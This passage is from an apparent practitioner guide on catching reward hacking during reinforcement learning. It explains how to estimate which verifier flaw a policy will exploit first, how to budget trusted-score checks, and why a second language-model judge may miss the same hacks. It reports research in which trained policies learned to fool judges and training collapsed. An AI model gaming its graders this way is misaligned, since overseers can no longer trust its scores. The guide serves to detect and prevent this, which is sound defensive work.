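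4. **Estimate which flaw the policy will reach first.** For each flaw that step 3 reveals, estimate the exposure, meaning the expected number of false passes per training step, which predicted the first exploit in experiments by Lyu and colleagues. A small sample can miss a dangerous pattern. If a pattern appears in 0.2% of 1,024 rollouts and always fools the judge, it earns about two false passes per step, close to the lowest exposure that led to exploitation in their main runs. A sample of 500 rollouts would contain only about one example. Among the more common patterns, the most urgent are those that usually accompany bad work, because Egashira and colleagues found that rewarding these led to collapse. If the flaw depends on a file that the agent doesn't need, remove the file. Otherwise, repair the verifier and repeat step 3.

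5. **Track a trusted score beside the reward, and stop when they part.** Training can look normal for hundreds of steps before the two diverge, as it did for Huang and colleagues. A check every ten steps seems reasonable, since in two of Lyu and colleagues' runs a new exploit emerged within 10 to 20 steps of the point at which the original one had appeared. At 11 cents a verdict, grading 200 rollouts costs $22, or about $200 over a run of 96 steps.

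The trusted score should come from people, hidden tests or a direct check of the final state, because another language model may miss the same hacks. Wong and colleagues trained policies against one judge, then gave the rollouts to three other judges. The accuracy of those judges had fallen by 30% to 34%, compared with 43% for the original judge. The trusted score must also stay out of the reward, or the policy could learn to exploit it too.

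When the two scores diverge, developers can return to a checkpoint from before the split, repair the verifier and repeat the earlier steps with that checkpoint's rollouts. A new run with the same verifier needs the same monitoring even if the last one went well, because the random seed alone can determine whether training collapses, as Li and colleagues found.
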